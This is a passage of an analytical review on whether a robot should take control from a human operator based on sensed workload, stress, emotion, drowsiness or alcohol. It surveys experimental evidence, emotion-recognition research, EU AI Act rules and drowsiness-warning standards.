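Teo and colleagues built a closed-loop system for a human-robot team. Their 62 participants, all psychology students, watched a map for changes while a simulated ground robot patrolled an area. In one scenario they also had to watch the robot's video for threats. The system first identified which bodily measures changed in each person between doing one task and doing two. It then counted every 30 seconds how many of these measures had shifted in the same way. After three high counts in a row, the robot began to beep whenever something changed on the map, and continued until the scenario ended. Participants who had not triggered the beeps after ten minutes received them anyway.

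When participants did both tasks, those who had triggered the beep detected 17 percentage points more changes with it than without it. Those who received it automatically detected about 8 points more. However, Teo and colleagues did not assign people to these groups at random, and those who triggered the beep started from a somewhat lower detection rate (39% against 44%), so they had more room to improve.

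The loop was also poor at detecting the second task. It triggered the beep for 15 of the 62 participants in the scenario with this task and for 10 of the 62 in the scenario without it. As a detector of the extra load, it had a sensitivity of about 24% and a specificity of about 84%. Some of the 15 may have triggered the beep in the first five minutes, before the second task began. Judged by performance, the index missed most of the people who were struggling. The 43 participants who never triggered the beep in either scenario still saw their own detection rate fall from 63% to 44% when the second task was added.

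### New people, new days and real work

Researchers calibrated the systems in these experiments on each participant shortly before the test. A rescue crew may have no time for that, particularly if a replacement operator takes over halfway through a mission. Researchers have since tested newer methods on people whose data was not used to train the program.

*ProtoGIB-Workload* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 methods of estimating workload from EEG, of which its own was the most accurate. *Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (Sale, Stolar and colleagues, 2026) used a webcam to track head, eye and mouth movements while people did four tasks at once.

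| Signal and participants | Workload levels | Accuracy on people in the training data | Accuracy on new people |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG, 48 people resting or multitasking | 2 | 96% | 81% |
| EEG, 36 people resting or doing mental arithmetic | 2 | 88% | 75% |
| EEG, 8 air traffic controllers in simulated scenarios | 5 | 82% | 29% |
| Webcam, 72 people multitasking | 3 | 85% | 43% |

The controllers' data are the closest to a real takeover decision, because the workload levels ranged from rest to handling an emergency. On a new controller, the best method was only slightly better than guessing, which would be right 20% of the time, and the other 12 methods scored between 20% and 26%. The dataset covered only eight controllers, and a larger one might give better results. The two-level results are much better, but they only separate people who are working from people who are resting, while a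 takeover rule would have to separate busy operators from overloaded ones.

A plausible cause of the drop in accuracy is that a program can learn to recognise individuals instead of workload. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that the pattern of connections in EEG is often more similar across different tasks in one person than across different people doing the same task.

Personal calibration helps but may take time. Sale and colleagues' personal models reached 50% accuracy with two minutes of video at each level of difficulty. Accuracy rose to 73% with more data and was still rising when all the data had been used. The models may also have relied on movements specific to the task rather than signs of workload. People opened their mouths more at higher difficulty, probably because they had more radio messages to answer, and looked down more, probably to find the keyboard. A model trained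 on such movements could fail in a job that involves different ones.

Results from wearable sensors are similar. *Synheart Capacity* (2026) tested a model on each of 21 people after training it on the other 20, and reported a balanced accuracy of 71% for effort and stress together. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing would give 50%.

A system calibrated on one day may be less accurate the next. The 2026 review *Dataset Fragmentation, Cognitive Variability, and Reproducibility Challenges in EEG-Based Brain–Computer Interfaces* explains that electrodes sit in slightly different places and that people learn the task or arrive more tired. *EEG-Driven Decoding Framework for Passenger Hazard Perception in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2026) measured this effect in passengers judging whether traffic situations were dangerous. All the models did worse on recordings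 from a different day. The best had a balanced accuracy of 77%, and the weakest, at 54%, was close to guessing. The study tested hazard perception rather than workload, but both are decoded from EEG, so the same drift would affect a takeover rule.

Recalibrating before every shift would reduce the problem, but it assumes the operator is fit at the time. If an operator arrives exhausted, the system will record exhaustion as normal. The calibration must also include a demanding task, but nobody can stage a real emergency.

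There is even less evidence from professionals at work. *Towards fNIRS foundation models* (2026), which brings together 67 public datasets, includes one from 14 airline pilots. They flew a simplified cruise in a simulator while doing a memory exercise that required them to compare each sound with one they had heard up to three sounds earlier, so much of their workload came from the exercise rather than from flying. The dataset has only one recording per pilot, so it cannot show whether a workload estimate would still work a week later. Another public dataset, described in *SHAP analysis of an improved EEG-based mental workload classification framework*, has three sessions a week apart, but its 15 participants did a standard laboratory multitasking test. *Passive brain-computer interfaces*, a 2026 editorial by Ronca, Longo and colleagues, describes devices that monitor mental states from brain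 activity as increasingly realistic candidates for use outside the laboratory. This is a weaker claim than saying they are ready to decide who drives.

### From high workload to impairment

Suppose that these problems were solved and the robot could measure workload well. It would still need to know how often a heavily loaded operator is impaired. Let q be the probability that workload is high, given the readings. If the readings reveal nothing else about impairment, then

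p = q × P(impaired | high workload) + (1 − q) × P(impaired | workload not high).

Suppose, for illustration, that q is 90%, that one in five heavily loaded operators is impaired, and that one in fifty of the others is. Then p is about 18%. In the earlier example, this would exceed the better robot's 5% threshold, but not the 25% threshold that applied once the formula included the wrong done to a fit operator, or the worse robot's 47% threshold. A perfect workload sensor would raise p only to 20%. Better sensors stop helping beyond a certain point, and the decision then depends on how closely workload and impairment are linked.

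The link between workload and performance varies from task to task. In Teo and colleagues' experiment, adding a second task clearly made people worse at the first, but the researchers had chosen the task partly because earlier studies had shown this effect. They note that workload-driven aid is useful only where high demands reduce performance. On other tasks, people often compensate by trying harder, and may even enjoy the challenge. In Sale and colleagues' experiment, participants became worse at tracking a target and managing resources as the difficulty rose, but they answered radio messages more accurately, though more slowly.

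Sale and colleagues also identified the level of task difficulty with 85% accuracy from the webcam, but with only 55% accuracy from records of how well people were doing the tasks. This is encouraging for measuring workload but less so for a takeover rule, because if performance is such a poor indicator of workload, workload is probably a poor indicator of performance.

Skilled operators in an emergency are the hardest case. An experienced controller separating two converging aircraft has a high workload because the job is difficult and takes their full attention. In Zhang and colleagues' data, handling an emergency is labelled as the top of the workload scale. A takeover rule trained on those labels would tend to remove controllers during emergencies, including controllers who were managing well. For the same reason, a robot could take control from an operator who is steering it around a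 hole in the floor of the damaged building.

Aricò and colleagues cite evidence that performance declines when workload is very low, as well as when events come too fast. A bored operator who has watched a robot drive itself for an hour may miss an obstacle, but a rule triggered only by high workload would classify that person as fit. Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues (2019), in *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation*, designed an EEG-based system to address the loss of vigilance in controllers of highly automated systems. A takeover would leave a bored operator with even less to do, when the appropriate response may be to give them more.

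The measures also disagree. One person may respond strongly in EEG but weakly in heart activity, and another the reverse, so Teo and colleagues selected a different set of signals for each participant. The kind of demand matters too, so a program trained on memory tasks may not recognise the load from multitasking. *Discrepancies in Mental Workload Estimation* (2025) reports that EEG and self-ratings diverged when people evaluated data visualisations. A designer could require several measures to agree before the robot takes over, which would mean fewer takeovers from fit operators but more missed cases of impairment.

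Teo and colleagues point out that a drop in performance can trigger aid without any estimate of workload. They see workload as more useful where performance is hard to monitor continuously, or where the aim is to act before performance declines. An inspection robot can continuously record its speed, progress and distance from the walls, so the main reason to measure its operator's workload as well would be to get an earlier warning. But the experiments described here do not show how often high workload is followed by dangerous driving.

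### Offering help and refusing to return control

Most of the positive results from closed-loop systems come from experiments in which the system helped the operator. Aricò and colleagues' system simplified a display, Teo and colleagues' robot beeped, and Fessonia issued warnings. The participants kept control of their main task throughout.

Help can be worthwhile even if the detector is poor. Teo and colleagues' loop missed most of the people with two tasks, but those it helped still improved. Its mistakes caused some harm, though not much. Among participants who had only the map to watch, the ten who triggered the beep made more false alarms once it started, while the others made fewer. The beep also seemed to draw attention away from the threats in the video. If the same detector had been used to decide who could drive the robot, it would have left most of the struggling participants in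 control and taken control from 10 of the 62 people in the easier scenario.

Some designers have limited the harm from such mistakes. Afergan (2014) describes a simulated drone task that became easier or harder depending on the operator's measured state. The system made a change only when confidence in its estimate was high, and only to parts of the display that the operator had no reason to be watching. A robot could follow the first rule before taking control, but not the second, because the operator is watching what the takeover would change.

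A few experiments moved control of a task between person and machine. Aricò and colleagues recount that Freeman and colleagues built one of the first EEG loops, which switched a tracking task between manual and automatic mode and reduced people's workload. Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, compared switching triggered by EEG with switching chosen by the operator. These studies come closer to an override, since the computer sometimes decided when the person would steer. But Bailey and colleagues measured task performance, situation awareness and workload, and did not examine what should happen when an operator demands control and the computer's reading suggests they should not have it.

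Chatzithanos and colleagues mention handing control to the robot only as a future use of Fessonia. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), Panagopoulos, Petousakis and colleagues tested a rule that keeps a robot in autonomous mode while its operator is looking away from the screen, but the rule relied on the direction of the operator's head, not on workload. Closed-loop research continues, for example in *Prototyping and Evaluating a Real-time Neuro-Adaptive Virtual Reality Flight Training System* (2025), but *Spatial–Temporal EEG Imaging for Dual-Loop Neuro-Adaptive Simulation* (2026) reports that most studies of this kind still only estimate the person's state. None of the experiments described here tested a machine that refused an operator's request for control because the operator's workload was too high.

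A takeover would also change the workload that the robot is measuring. In Aricò and colleagues' experiment, heavy traffic raised the EEG index when the aids were off, but not significantly when the loop could switch them on. If a robot takes over the driving completely, its operator's workload will probably fall much further. A rule that returned control whenever workload was low would then return it at once, possibly to someone who would be overloaded again within a minute. Averaging over 30 seconds would slow this cycle but not end it. Teo and colleagues avoided the cycle by never withdrawing the aid. That is reasonable for a beep, but a robot that never returned control would lock the operator out for the rest of the mission. The robot needs an estimate of how well the operator would drive after getting control back, and a low workload reading from someone who is not driving does not provide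 one.

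## Do stress and emotion show whether an operator can still perform?

Workload falls as soon as an operator stops driving, but stress and emotion can last longer. An operator who was frightened or furious while driving may still be so when they ask for control back. A robot could therefore try to use these states to predict how well the operator would drive. This would work only if the robot could detect the state from outward signs and the state made people drive markedly worse.

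### How sensors detect stress

Stress activates the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for action by speeding up the heart and making the sweat glands more active. Sweat conducts electricity, so a wristband can measure this as a rise in skin conductance. Researchers distinguish the slowly changing "tonic" level of skin conductance from brief responses to single events, such as a loud bang. Stress also leads the adrenal glands to release cortisol, a hormone that laboratories can measure in saliva. The voice may change too, often becoming higher and faster, and a program could check the operator's radio messages for this.

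All these signs of stress and emotion have other causes. People sweat when they are hot, and they raise their voices over a noisy generator. Both good and bad news can make the heart race. Exertion is a particular problem because it often affects the body more than stress does.

Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol*, recorded six adults on three days. The participants rested on one day, cycled hard on another, and did a mock job interview and mental arithmetic on the third. Their average heart rate was 68 beats per minute at rest, 97 under psychological stress and 176 while cycling. Tonic skin conductance rose more than three times as high during cycling as during the interview and arithmetic.

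The researchers then trained a program on five participants and tested it on the sixth, repeating this for each person. Using only the wearable sensors, the program recognised psychological stress in half of the ten-minute periods when it was present and classified the other half as rest. Adding cortisol raised the share it recognised to 83%. But cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the stressful task began, and the researchers estimated the values between saliva samples from both the previous sample and the next one, which a robot deciding whether to return control would not yet have.

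*Separating Acute Psychological Stress from Physical Exertion in Biometric Signals* (2026) compared five bodily measures while people did a memory exercise at different levels of physical activity. Heart rate and muscle activity in the shoulders depended almost entirely on physical activity. Only tonic skin conductance rose consistently with the mental task, and the effects of mental task and exertion simply added together. One can write this as

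G = b + e + s

where G is the measured skin conductance, b the person's resting level, e the effect of exertion and s the effect of stress. A motion sensor could help to estimate e, as the study suggests, and subtracting it would leave s. In a hot building the equation would need a further term for heat, which a motion sensor cannot measure.

Stress is easier to detect in people who are sitting still. In the 2026 master's thesis *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu induced different levels of stress in 30 people in a driving simulator. A program using pulse and skin conductance classified stress with 88% accuracy in people whose data it had not been trained on. This is a good result, and a remote operator in a parked vehicle is in a similar position to these drivers, as long as the operator stays seated.

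A strong bodily response can also mean that an operator is alert to danger. *Exploring driving anger-caused impairment of takeover performance among professional taxi drivers* (2024) compared angry and calm drivers in a simulator. The angry drivers perceived hazards less well, as shown partly by their smaller skin conductance responses. A robot that treated every jump in skin conductance as harmful stress might therefore take control from drivers who had noticed the danger.

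### The inverted U

The usual reason for thinking that high arousal impairs people is the Yerkes–Dodson law. In its popular form, performance is best at moderate arousal and declines on either side. In the original experiments, published in 1908, Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to tell a light passage from a dark one and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. The mice learned faster with stronger shocks when the difference in brightness was obvious, but learned fastest with moderate shocks when it was subtle. Yerkes and Dodson studied how the strength of punishment affected the speed of learning, and did not measure arousal.

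The single curve became popular later. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* traces it to the psychologist Donald Hebb, whose 1950s graph left out task difficulty. According to *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models*, this misrepresents the original findings, in which high arousal was harmful only on harder tasks.

Most researchers still accept that people perform best when their arousal is somewhere between drowsiness and panic, but *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* notes that the exact form of the curve relating arousal to performance is still disputed. The curve is also hard to test, because researchers can often decide afterwards where on it their participants were. In *A decrease in physiological arousal accompanied by stable behavioral performance*, people's arousal was higher at the start of a recall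 test than later, but their recall did not change. The paper concludes that everyone was probably in the optimal part of the curve. That may be right, but a robot needs to know beforehand where an operator is on the curve.

Even if the inverted U were exactly right, it would not provide one cut-off for all operators and tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that a sensor scores arousal from 0 to 10, and that performance out of 100 is

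100 − 4 × (a − a\*)²

where a is the operator's arousal and a\* the best level for the task. If a score of 64 or more counts as fit, operators are fit as long as their arousal is within 3 points of a\*. Let a\* be 4 for steering through rubble and 7 for driving down an empty corridor. An operator with an arousal of 8 then scores 36 in the rubble and 96 in the corridor, while one with an arousal of 3 scores 96 in the rubble and 36 in the corridor. A robot that took control whenever arousal exceeded 7 would be right about the first operator in the rubble and wrong in the corridor. It would also miss the second operator's poor performance in the corridor.

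The best level of arousal probably also depends on the person. Practice makes a task easier, so an experienced operator may drive well at a level that would overwhelm a beginner. The robot would need a separate curve of performance against arousal for each operator and task, which it could draw only by observing how well the operator performs.

### Emotion when a driver resumes control from a car

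The most relevant experiments on emotion involve cars with conditional automation. The driver may watch a film while the car drives, but must resume control when the car signals that it has reached its limits. Researchers also call this a takeover, although here the human takes over from the machine.

Du, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Examining the Effects of Emotional Valence and Arousal on Takeover Performance*, tested 32 university students in a desktop simulator and analysed the results of 31. The students watched film clips chosen to make them sad, angry, happy or calm. Towards the end of the clips, the car signalled them to take over, four seconds before it would reach an obstacle such as a cyclist or a construction site. Each student did this four times and afterwards rated how pleasant their feelings had been (valence) and how activated they had felt (arousal) during the clips.

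| Emotion during the clips | Time to respond (s) | Peak acceleration (m/s²) | Peak jerk (m/s³) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpleasant, low arousal | 1.88 | 6.56 | 113 | 0.98 |
| Unpleasant, high arousal | 1.69 | 6.14 | 115 | 0.77 |
| Pleasant, low arousal | 1.79 | 5.85 | 94 | 0.72 |
| Pleasant, high arousal | 1.88 | 3.95 | 42 | 0.67 |

Drivers in a pleasant mood drove more smoothly, with lower peak acceleration (p = 0.04) and lower jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes (p = 0.01). Valence, or how pleasant their mood was, had no significant effect on how quickly they responded (p = 0.84) or how close they came to a collision, measured by the minimum time to collision (p = 0.28). Arousal had no significant effect on any of the four measures, although the smoothest driving came from people who were happy and highly aroused.

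The experiment had no neutral condition, so it cannot show whether unpleasant emotions made people drive worse or pleasant ones made them drive better. The researchers also could not calculate a minimum time to collision for the five crashes, so the measure most closely related to safety omits the worst outcomes.

Du and colleagues suggest that a car could help an upset driver feel better, or could delay or avoid handing over control. Helping the driver seems reasonable, but their results give little support for delaying or avoiding the handover. A car with conditional automation hands over control because it cannot handle what is ahead, so its own expected loss, M in the threshold formula, is high at that moment. An upset driver's rougher steering would rarely justify leaving the car in control.

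The evidence that anger impairs drivers is stronger. In the study of taxi drivers, 47 professionals drove in three situations: the car asked them to take over, they had to notice the need themselves, or taking over was optional. When a takeover was necessary, angry drivers took longer to resume control and then kept their lane less steadily. When it was optional, they were more likely to switch the automation off, and they drove more aggressively afterwards, for example by refusing to give way.

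Sanghavi, Zhang and Jeon (2023), in *Exploring the Influence of Driver Affective State and Auditory Display Urgency*, found a somewhat different pattern in 36 people who were playing an online game when the car signaled for help. Angry participants drove faster and took longer to change lanes than neutral ones, but they responded just as quickly and did not differ in where they looked. Higher-pitched and more frequently repeated alert sounds did produce faster responses.

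Other experiments found smaller or less consistent effects. Zieger, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents*, asked 48 students to write about a happy, angry or neutral memory before driving with a robot assistant that gave either fully or partly correct information. Emotion affected jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) only in combination with the assistant's reliability, and the other driving measures showed no significant differences. In Liu's experiment, high stress made people worse at keeping their lane, but on the highway it also made them drive more cautiously.

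*ViE-Take* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers 252 takeovers by 21 drivers. The strongest correlation it reports between emotion and an objective measure of driving is −0.24, between valence and the minimum time to collision. Squaring this suggests that valence accounts for about 6% of the variation. The negative sign implies that happier drivers came closer to a collision, although Wang and colleagues interpret the result as a possible safety benefit of positive emotions. Happier drivers also came closer on average in Du and colleagues' experiment, but that difference was not significant. Drivers in a pleasant mood may brake less hard, which makes the ride smoother but leaves less room for error.

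Sadness often involves low arousal, so a robot that relies on signs of arousal, such as a racing heart, could miss a sad driver who is making as many mistakes as an angry one. Jeon (2016), in *Don't cry while you're driving*, induced anger, sadness or a neutral mood in 61 young people, who then drove a car manually. Both the angry and the sad drivers made more errors than the neutral ones, although they judged risks no differently. There is little evidence on sadness during takeovers. Lo, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *Mental States and Machine*, included it among seven mental states, but their pilot study had only six participants.

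Data from real roads suggest a much larger effect. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of everyday driving by Dingus and colleagues, which found that the risk of a crash was 9.8 times as high when drivers were visibly angry, sad, crying or agitated. Some of this increase may be due to whatever upset the driver, such as an argument with a passenger or another car cutting in. If emotion caused all of it, and expected loss rose in proportion, then H0 = 1 and H1 = 9.8. The better robot in the earlier example (M = 2) should then keep control if the chance that its operator is in such a state exceeds 11%, or 43% if we include the wrong done to a fit operator (W = 5). The worse robot (M = 10) should never keep control, because even an upset operator would be expected to do less damage.

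The taxi drivers' behaviour suggests that a request for control can be a sign of anger as well as of attention. In *Effect of situational factors known to elicit anger*, 313 people rated how willing they would be to take over from an automated car in various scenarios, and they were more willing when the driving environment conflicted with the goal of their trip. An operator who is angry because the robot is driving away from a trapped colleague has a good reason to want control, so a robot that discounted angry requests would sometimes ignore the most important ones.

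### Can a machine recognise emotion at all?

Even if anger were a good enough reason to keep control from an operator, the robot would still have to recognise it. Du and colleagues cite a program that used faces and EEG to distinguish nine emotions with about 97% accuracy. In such tests, accuracy means agreement with a label, which usually comes from the participant's own report or from the experimenter's assumption about what a film clip makes people feel. The two can differ. Drivers who watched Wang and colleagues' clips reported feeling the intended type of emotion between 57% and 75% of the time.

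In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and questioned whether each emotion has its own facial expression. They argued that a scowl, for example, reveals anger only if people usually scowl when angry and rarely scowl otherwise. These conditions correspond to a detector's sensitivity and specificity.

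Research has found that people scowl when angry or smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not often enough to diagnose an emotion from the face. A meta-analysis of 47 studies, covering 3,599 people, found the expected expression in only 19% of emotional episodes on average. At that rate, a robot that detected every scowl would still miss about four out of five angry operators if it looked only for the expected face. Even deliberate portrayals vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios and found that they portrayed only three of 13 emotions (fear, happiness and surprise) with moderate reliability and specificity.

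There is less evidence on the second condition, because most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion. Barrett and colleagues give examples where it does. In two studies of winning judo fighters, interacting with an audience predicted a supposedly genuine smile better than happiness did. *Context Reconsidered* includes a close-up of the tennis player Serena Williams just after she won a match at the US Open, and her expression is easy to misread without that context. An operator concentrating on a narrow doorway might likewise look angry without being angry.

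Bodily signals do not reliably show which emotion a person is feeling. Barrett and colleagues report that blood pressure can rise, fall or stay the same during anger, and that it also rises during other emotions. Individual studies often find a pattern of bodily changes that separates one emotion from another, but later studies fail to reproduce it. Better computer vision would not solve this problem, because identifying a scowl correctly does not show why the person is scowling. Computer vision has also been less accurate outside the laboratory. In a 2017 competition, programs were less than 83% accurate at identifying facial movements in everyday images, compared with over 90% in good laboratory conditions, although the technology has improved since then.

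Other psychologists disagree. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) concluded from a further meta-analysis that emotions had no meaningful link to their predicted expressions. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023) replied that their data showed a substantial link, larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses in personality and social psychology. Both sides can be right about the numbers. A correlation of about 0.3, as in the analysis that Barrett and colleagues cite, is respectable in psychology and strong evidence that faces and emotions are related, but it is far too weak to establish what one operator is feeling at a given moment.

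A different reply is that the six stereotyped expressions are the wrong thing to test. *Mapping the Passions* proposed replacing the "basic six" with a larger set of emotional dimensions. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 videos of people's reactions in North America, Europe and Japan, and found 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the emotions people reported. Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to relate expressions to social situations across cultures, according to the abstract reproduced in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (Bownds, 2020).

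If these researchers are right, a program trained on many kinds of expression could do considerably better than one that looks for scowls. But people from different cultures may interpret faces differently. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found little evidence of universal emotion perception among the Hadza of Tanzania. Such differences would matter for a detector if its training data were labelled using people's judgements.

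Recent research on drivers leaves it uncertain how well such systems perform on real roads. Wu, Nartey and colleagues (2026), in *Driver state detection and recognition in conditional automated driving*, reviewed 85 studies of driver monitoring and found that only 12 directly involved conditional automation. They called for more representative participants and longer road tests. Many of the experiments described above used students or other people in their twenties. Even in such samples, groups can differ widely. In Wang and colleagues' study, clips meant to make people happy and excited did so 85% of the time for women and 47% for men. *Dynamics of Affective States During Takeover Requests in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) extended this research to older adults with and without cognitive impairment.

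### The European ban on inferring emotions at work

EU law may prohibit employers from using such a detector. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except systems intended for "medical or safety reasons" (Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published its interpretation of it in *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025).

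The EU AI Act's ban on emotion recognition does not cover physical states. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that Recital 18 lists anger, sadness and excitement among the emotions, and excludes pain and fatigue. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* reports that the guidelines allow an employer to use AI to detect fatigue in professional pilots to prevent accidents. A system may also detect that a worker is smiling, but inferring that the worker is happy counts as emotion recognition, according to Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses*.

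The ban applies only to systems that use biometric data. The law firm Freshfields gives facial expressions, body movements and typing patterns as examples of such data, and adds that the Commission also applies the ban to inferring a person's intentions. A program that measured the robot's distance from the walls would not use the operator's biometric data, but one that analysed how the operator moved the joystick might. Even then, the ban would apply only if the program inferred an emotion or intention rather than, say, fatigue.

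Stress is hard to classify because it is both a bodily and a mental response. Recital 18's list of emotions does not include it, but the list is not exhaustive. A takeover rule based on stress would fall outside the ban if a regulator treated stress as a physical state like fatigue, but if the regulator treated it as an emotion, the employer would have to rely on the safety exception.

A takeover rule could plausibly fall under that exception because its purpose is to prevent accidents, but the Commission wants the exception interpreted narrowly. According to Lewis Silkin's *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), it does not cover monitoring general wellbeing, and a system to detect burnout or depression at work would remain illegal. The exception would more plausibly cover a robot that measured stress only while someone was in danger, and used the result only to decide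 who should drive, than one that recorded operators' stress throughout their shifts and reported it to a manager. The employer would also need evidence that the system made people safer, and it is hard to argue that safety requires stress readings if they are a poor guide to how well someone drives.

The ban would not apply to someone driving their own car for private purposes, because they are not at work. A taxi driver in the same model would be at work, so a manufacturer that used anger as a reason to refuse a driver control might face different rules depending on whether the driver was working.

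### What a detector adds to watching the driving

If an angry operator speeds or swerves, the driving is evidence of impairment even if nobody recognises the anger. A stress or emotion detector, like a workload sensor, is therefore useful only if it reveals something that the driving does not.

One can express this using odds, which are the probability that the operator is impaired divided by the probability that they are not:

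new odds = odds after watching the driving × L

where L is how many times as common the stress reading is among impaired operators as among fit operators *who drive in the same way*. If L is 1, the reading adds nothing. A detector can have an L close to 1 even if stress and bad driving are strongly related, because the robot has already taken the bad driving into account.

Suppose the robot estimates a 20% chance of impairment after watching the driving, so the odds are 0.25. A stress reading with L = 1.5 raises the chance to about 27%, just enough to pass the better robot's 25% threshold, which accounts for the wrong of overriding a fit operator. To pass the worse robot's 47% threshold, L would have to be at least 3.6. The experiments described here do not provide a value for L, because they compare stressed or emotional people with others without first matching them on how well they were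 driving.

A detector could be more useful when the operator is not driving and there is no performance to observe, as when a driver is watching a film in an automated car or an operator asks a robot to return control. Even then, a system need not identify the person's emotion. Wang and colleagues trained programs to predict takeover performance from drivers' faces, eyes and posture, together with data from the car. Their best accuracy was 80% for whether drivers were ready, 65% for whether they would respond quickly, and 48% for the quality of the takeover on a five-point scale. The prediction of takeover quality was the least accurate, though it matters most for deciding whether a robot should return control.

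If there is time, the robot can get better evidence by letting the operator drive. In an empty corridor, it could return control at walking pace and watch the steering for a few seconds before allowing full speed. Whether angry or calm, the operator would keep control if they steered well and lose it if they kept hitting the walls.

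## Are drowsiness, alcohol and unresponsiveness better criteria?

Traffic laws and vehicle safety standards rarely mention stress or anger, but many cover drivers who are sleepy, drunk or unresponsive. These states seem easier to define, and they can clearly make driving dangerous. A takeover rule based on one of them might avoid the problems of using stress or emotion as criteria, as long as a machine can detect the state while the operator is working.

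### Drowsiness

PERCLOS, short for percentage of eyelid closure, is the share of time that a person's eyes are almost shut, usually at least 80% closed. If a camera detects this for 9 of the last 60 seconds, PERCLOS is 15%. Ordinary blinks add little because each lasts a fraction of a second, whereas a sleepy person's eyelids close slowly and stay closed longer.

On the Karolinska sleepiness scale, people instead rate their own sleepiness from 1 (extremely alert) to 9. At level 7 they are sleepy but can stay awake without effort, at level 8 they need some effort, and at level 9 they are fighting sleep.

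*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) uses this scale to set the standard for drowsiness warning systems in cars, vans, lorries and buses that can exceed 70 km/h. Systems must warn the driver at level 8 or above and may do so at level 7. To validate a system, the manufacturer has at least ten people drive on a road or in a simulator and rate their sleepiness about every five minutes. The system passes if its average sensitivity is above 40%, or 35% for tests on open roads. Alternatively, the manufacturer can show statistically that sensitivity exceeds 20% for 95% of drivers, again with a slightly lower threshold for open roads.

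A system can therefore pass while missing more than half of drowsiness episodes. The scoring is also lenient, since a warning counts as correct if the driver's previous or next rating is 7 or above. The Commission says it chose a level that manufacturers could realistically reach because the technology is immature and drowsiness affects people differently.

The regulation sets no numerical limit on false alarms. Manufacturers must try to minimise errors, but the pass mark depends only on sensitivity. A system that sounded a warning every five minutes would meet the pass mark because it would catch every drowsy driver. Without a figure for specificity, nobody can work out from the standard how likely a driver who triggers a warning is to be drowsy.

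This is defensible for a warning, because a sleepy driver may decide to stop and rest, an alert driver warned by mistake loses only a second or two, and manufacturers may let drivers switch the warnings off. It would not be defensible for an override. The regulation provides for an override only to protect people during validation. Each participant tested on a real road must have a safety backup, such as a second driver with their own pedals, who intervenes if the participant becomes too drowsy to control the vehicle safely, a much stricter condition than level 8. After an intervention, the participant may not drive again in that test.

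Most of these systems infer drowsiness from how the person drives. TRL's *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring* reports that the first one in a production car, made by Volvo, used a forward-facing camera to track the car's position in its lane, and that many later ones relied on steering. Typical signs are more drift within the lane, or fewer small steering corrections combined with more large, fast ones. The Commission notes that such patterns are hard to interpret in towns, where drivers change direction constantly, and only requires the systems to work at higher speeds on multi-lane roads with visible markings. Steering through rubble in a damaged building would be even harder to interpret.

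A camera pointed at the operator's eyes could work there, but closed eyes do not prove sleep. In August 2026 a police officer in British Columbia saw a Tesla driver in rush-hour traffic with his eyes closed and both hands off the wheel. The driver denied having been asleep, according to B.C. RCMP's *Video shows police diverting from another call* (2026), and police fined him for driving without due care and attention. Five months earlier, officers had stopped a woman with her eyes closed and arms crossed, whom the headline of B.C. RCMP's *Don’t sleep and drive* (2026) describes as just "zoned out".

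A takeover rule could avoid this argument by using eye closure as the criterion. A driver whose eyes are shut for three seconds at 100 km/h travels about 83 metres without seeing the road, whether asleep or not. The rule would cover only the late stages of drowsiness. *DSM Dossier Guidance* (2022), from the European car safety rating programme Euro NCAP, lists drowsiness, microsleep (a few seconds of sleep), sleep and an unresponsive driver as separate states. The case for taking control is much stronger for the last three than for someone at level 8, who is still awake and may be driving adequately.

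The amount of harm drowsiness causes is also uncertain. The Commission attributes 10–25% of EU road crashes partly to fatigue. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) counted at least 684 deaths from drowsy driving in 2021, under 2% of US road deaths that year. These figures aren't directly comparable, since one covers crashes and the other deaths. NHTSA also thinks police records understate the problem. After a crash, a blood test can show that a driver was drunk but not that they were sleepy.

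### Alcohol

NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2024), a notice that sought evidence for a future rule, observed that engineers have no clear and consistent definition of impairment. It concentrated on alcohol partly because the law already defines a limit and instruments can measure it. The usual US limit is 0.08 grams of alcohol per decilitre of blood. Engineers are trying to detect it in cars in several ways:

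- **Breath sensing.** Alcohol passes from the blood into the air in the lungs. A sensor can shine infrared light through exhaled air and measure how much of it the alcohol absorbs. With a directed sensor, the driver blows towards it. A passive sensor samples the air in the car, so it must correct for dilution and separate the driver's breath from that of passengers.
- **Touch sensing.** The driver touches a surface such as the start button, and a sensor shines near-infrared light into the finger. The light that returns shows how much alcohol is in the tissue.
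- **Camera-based inference.** Software combines the driver's glances and facial features with the car's movements, such as drifting within the lane, and estimates whether the driver is drunk.

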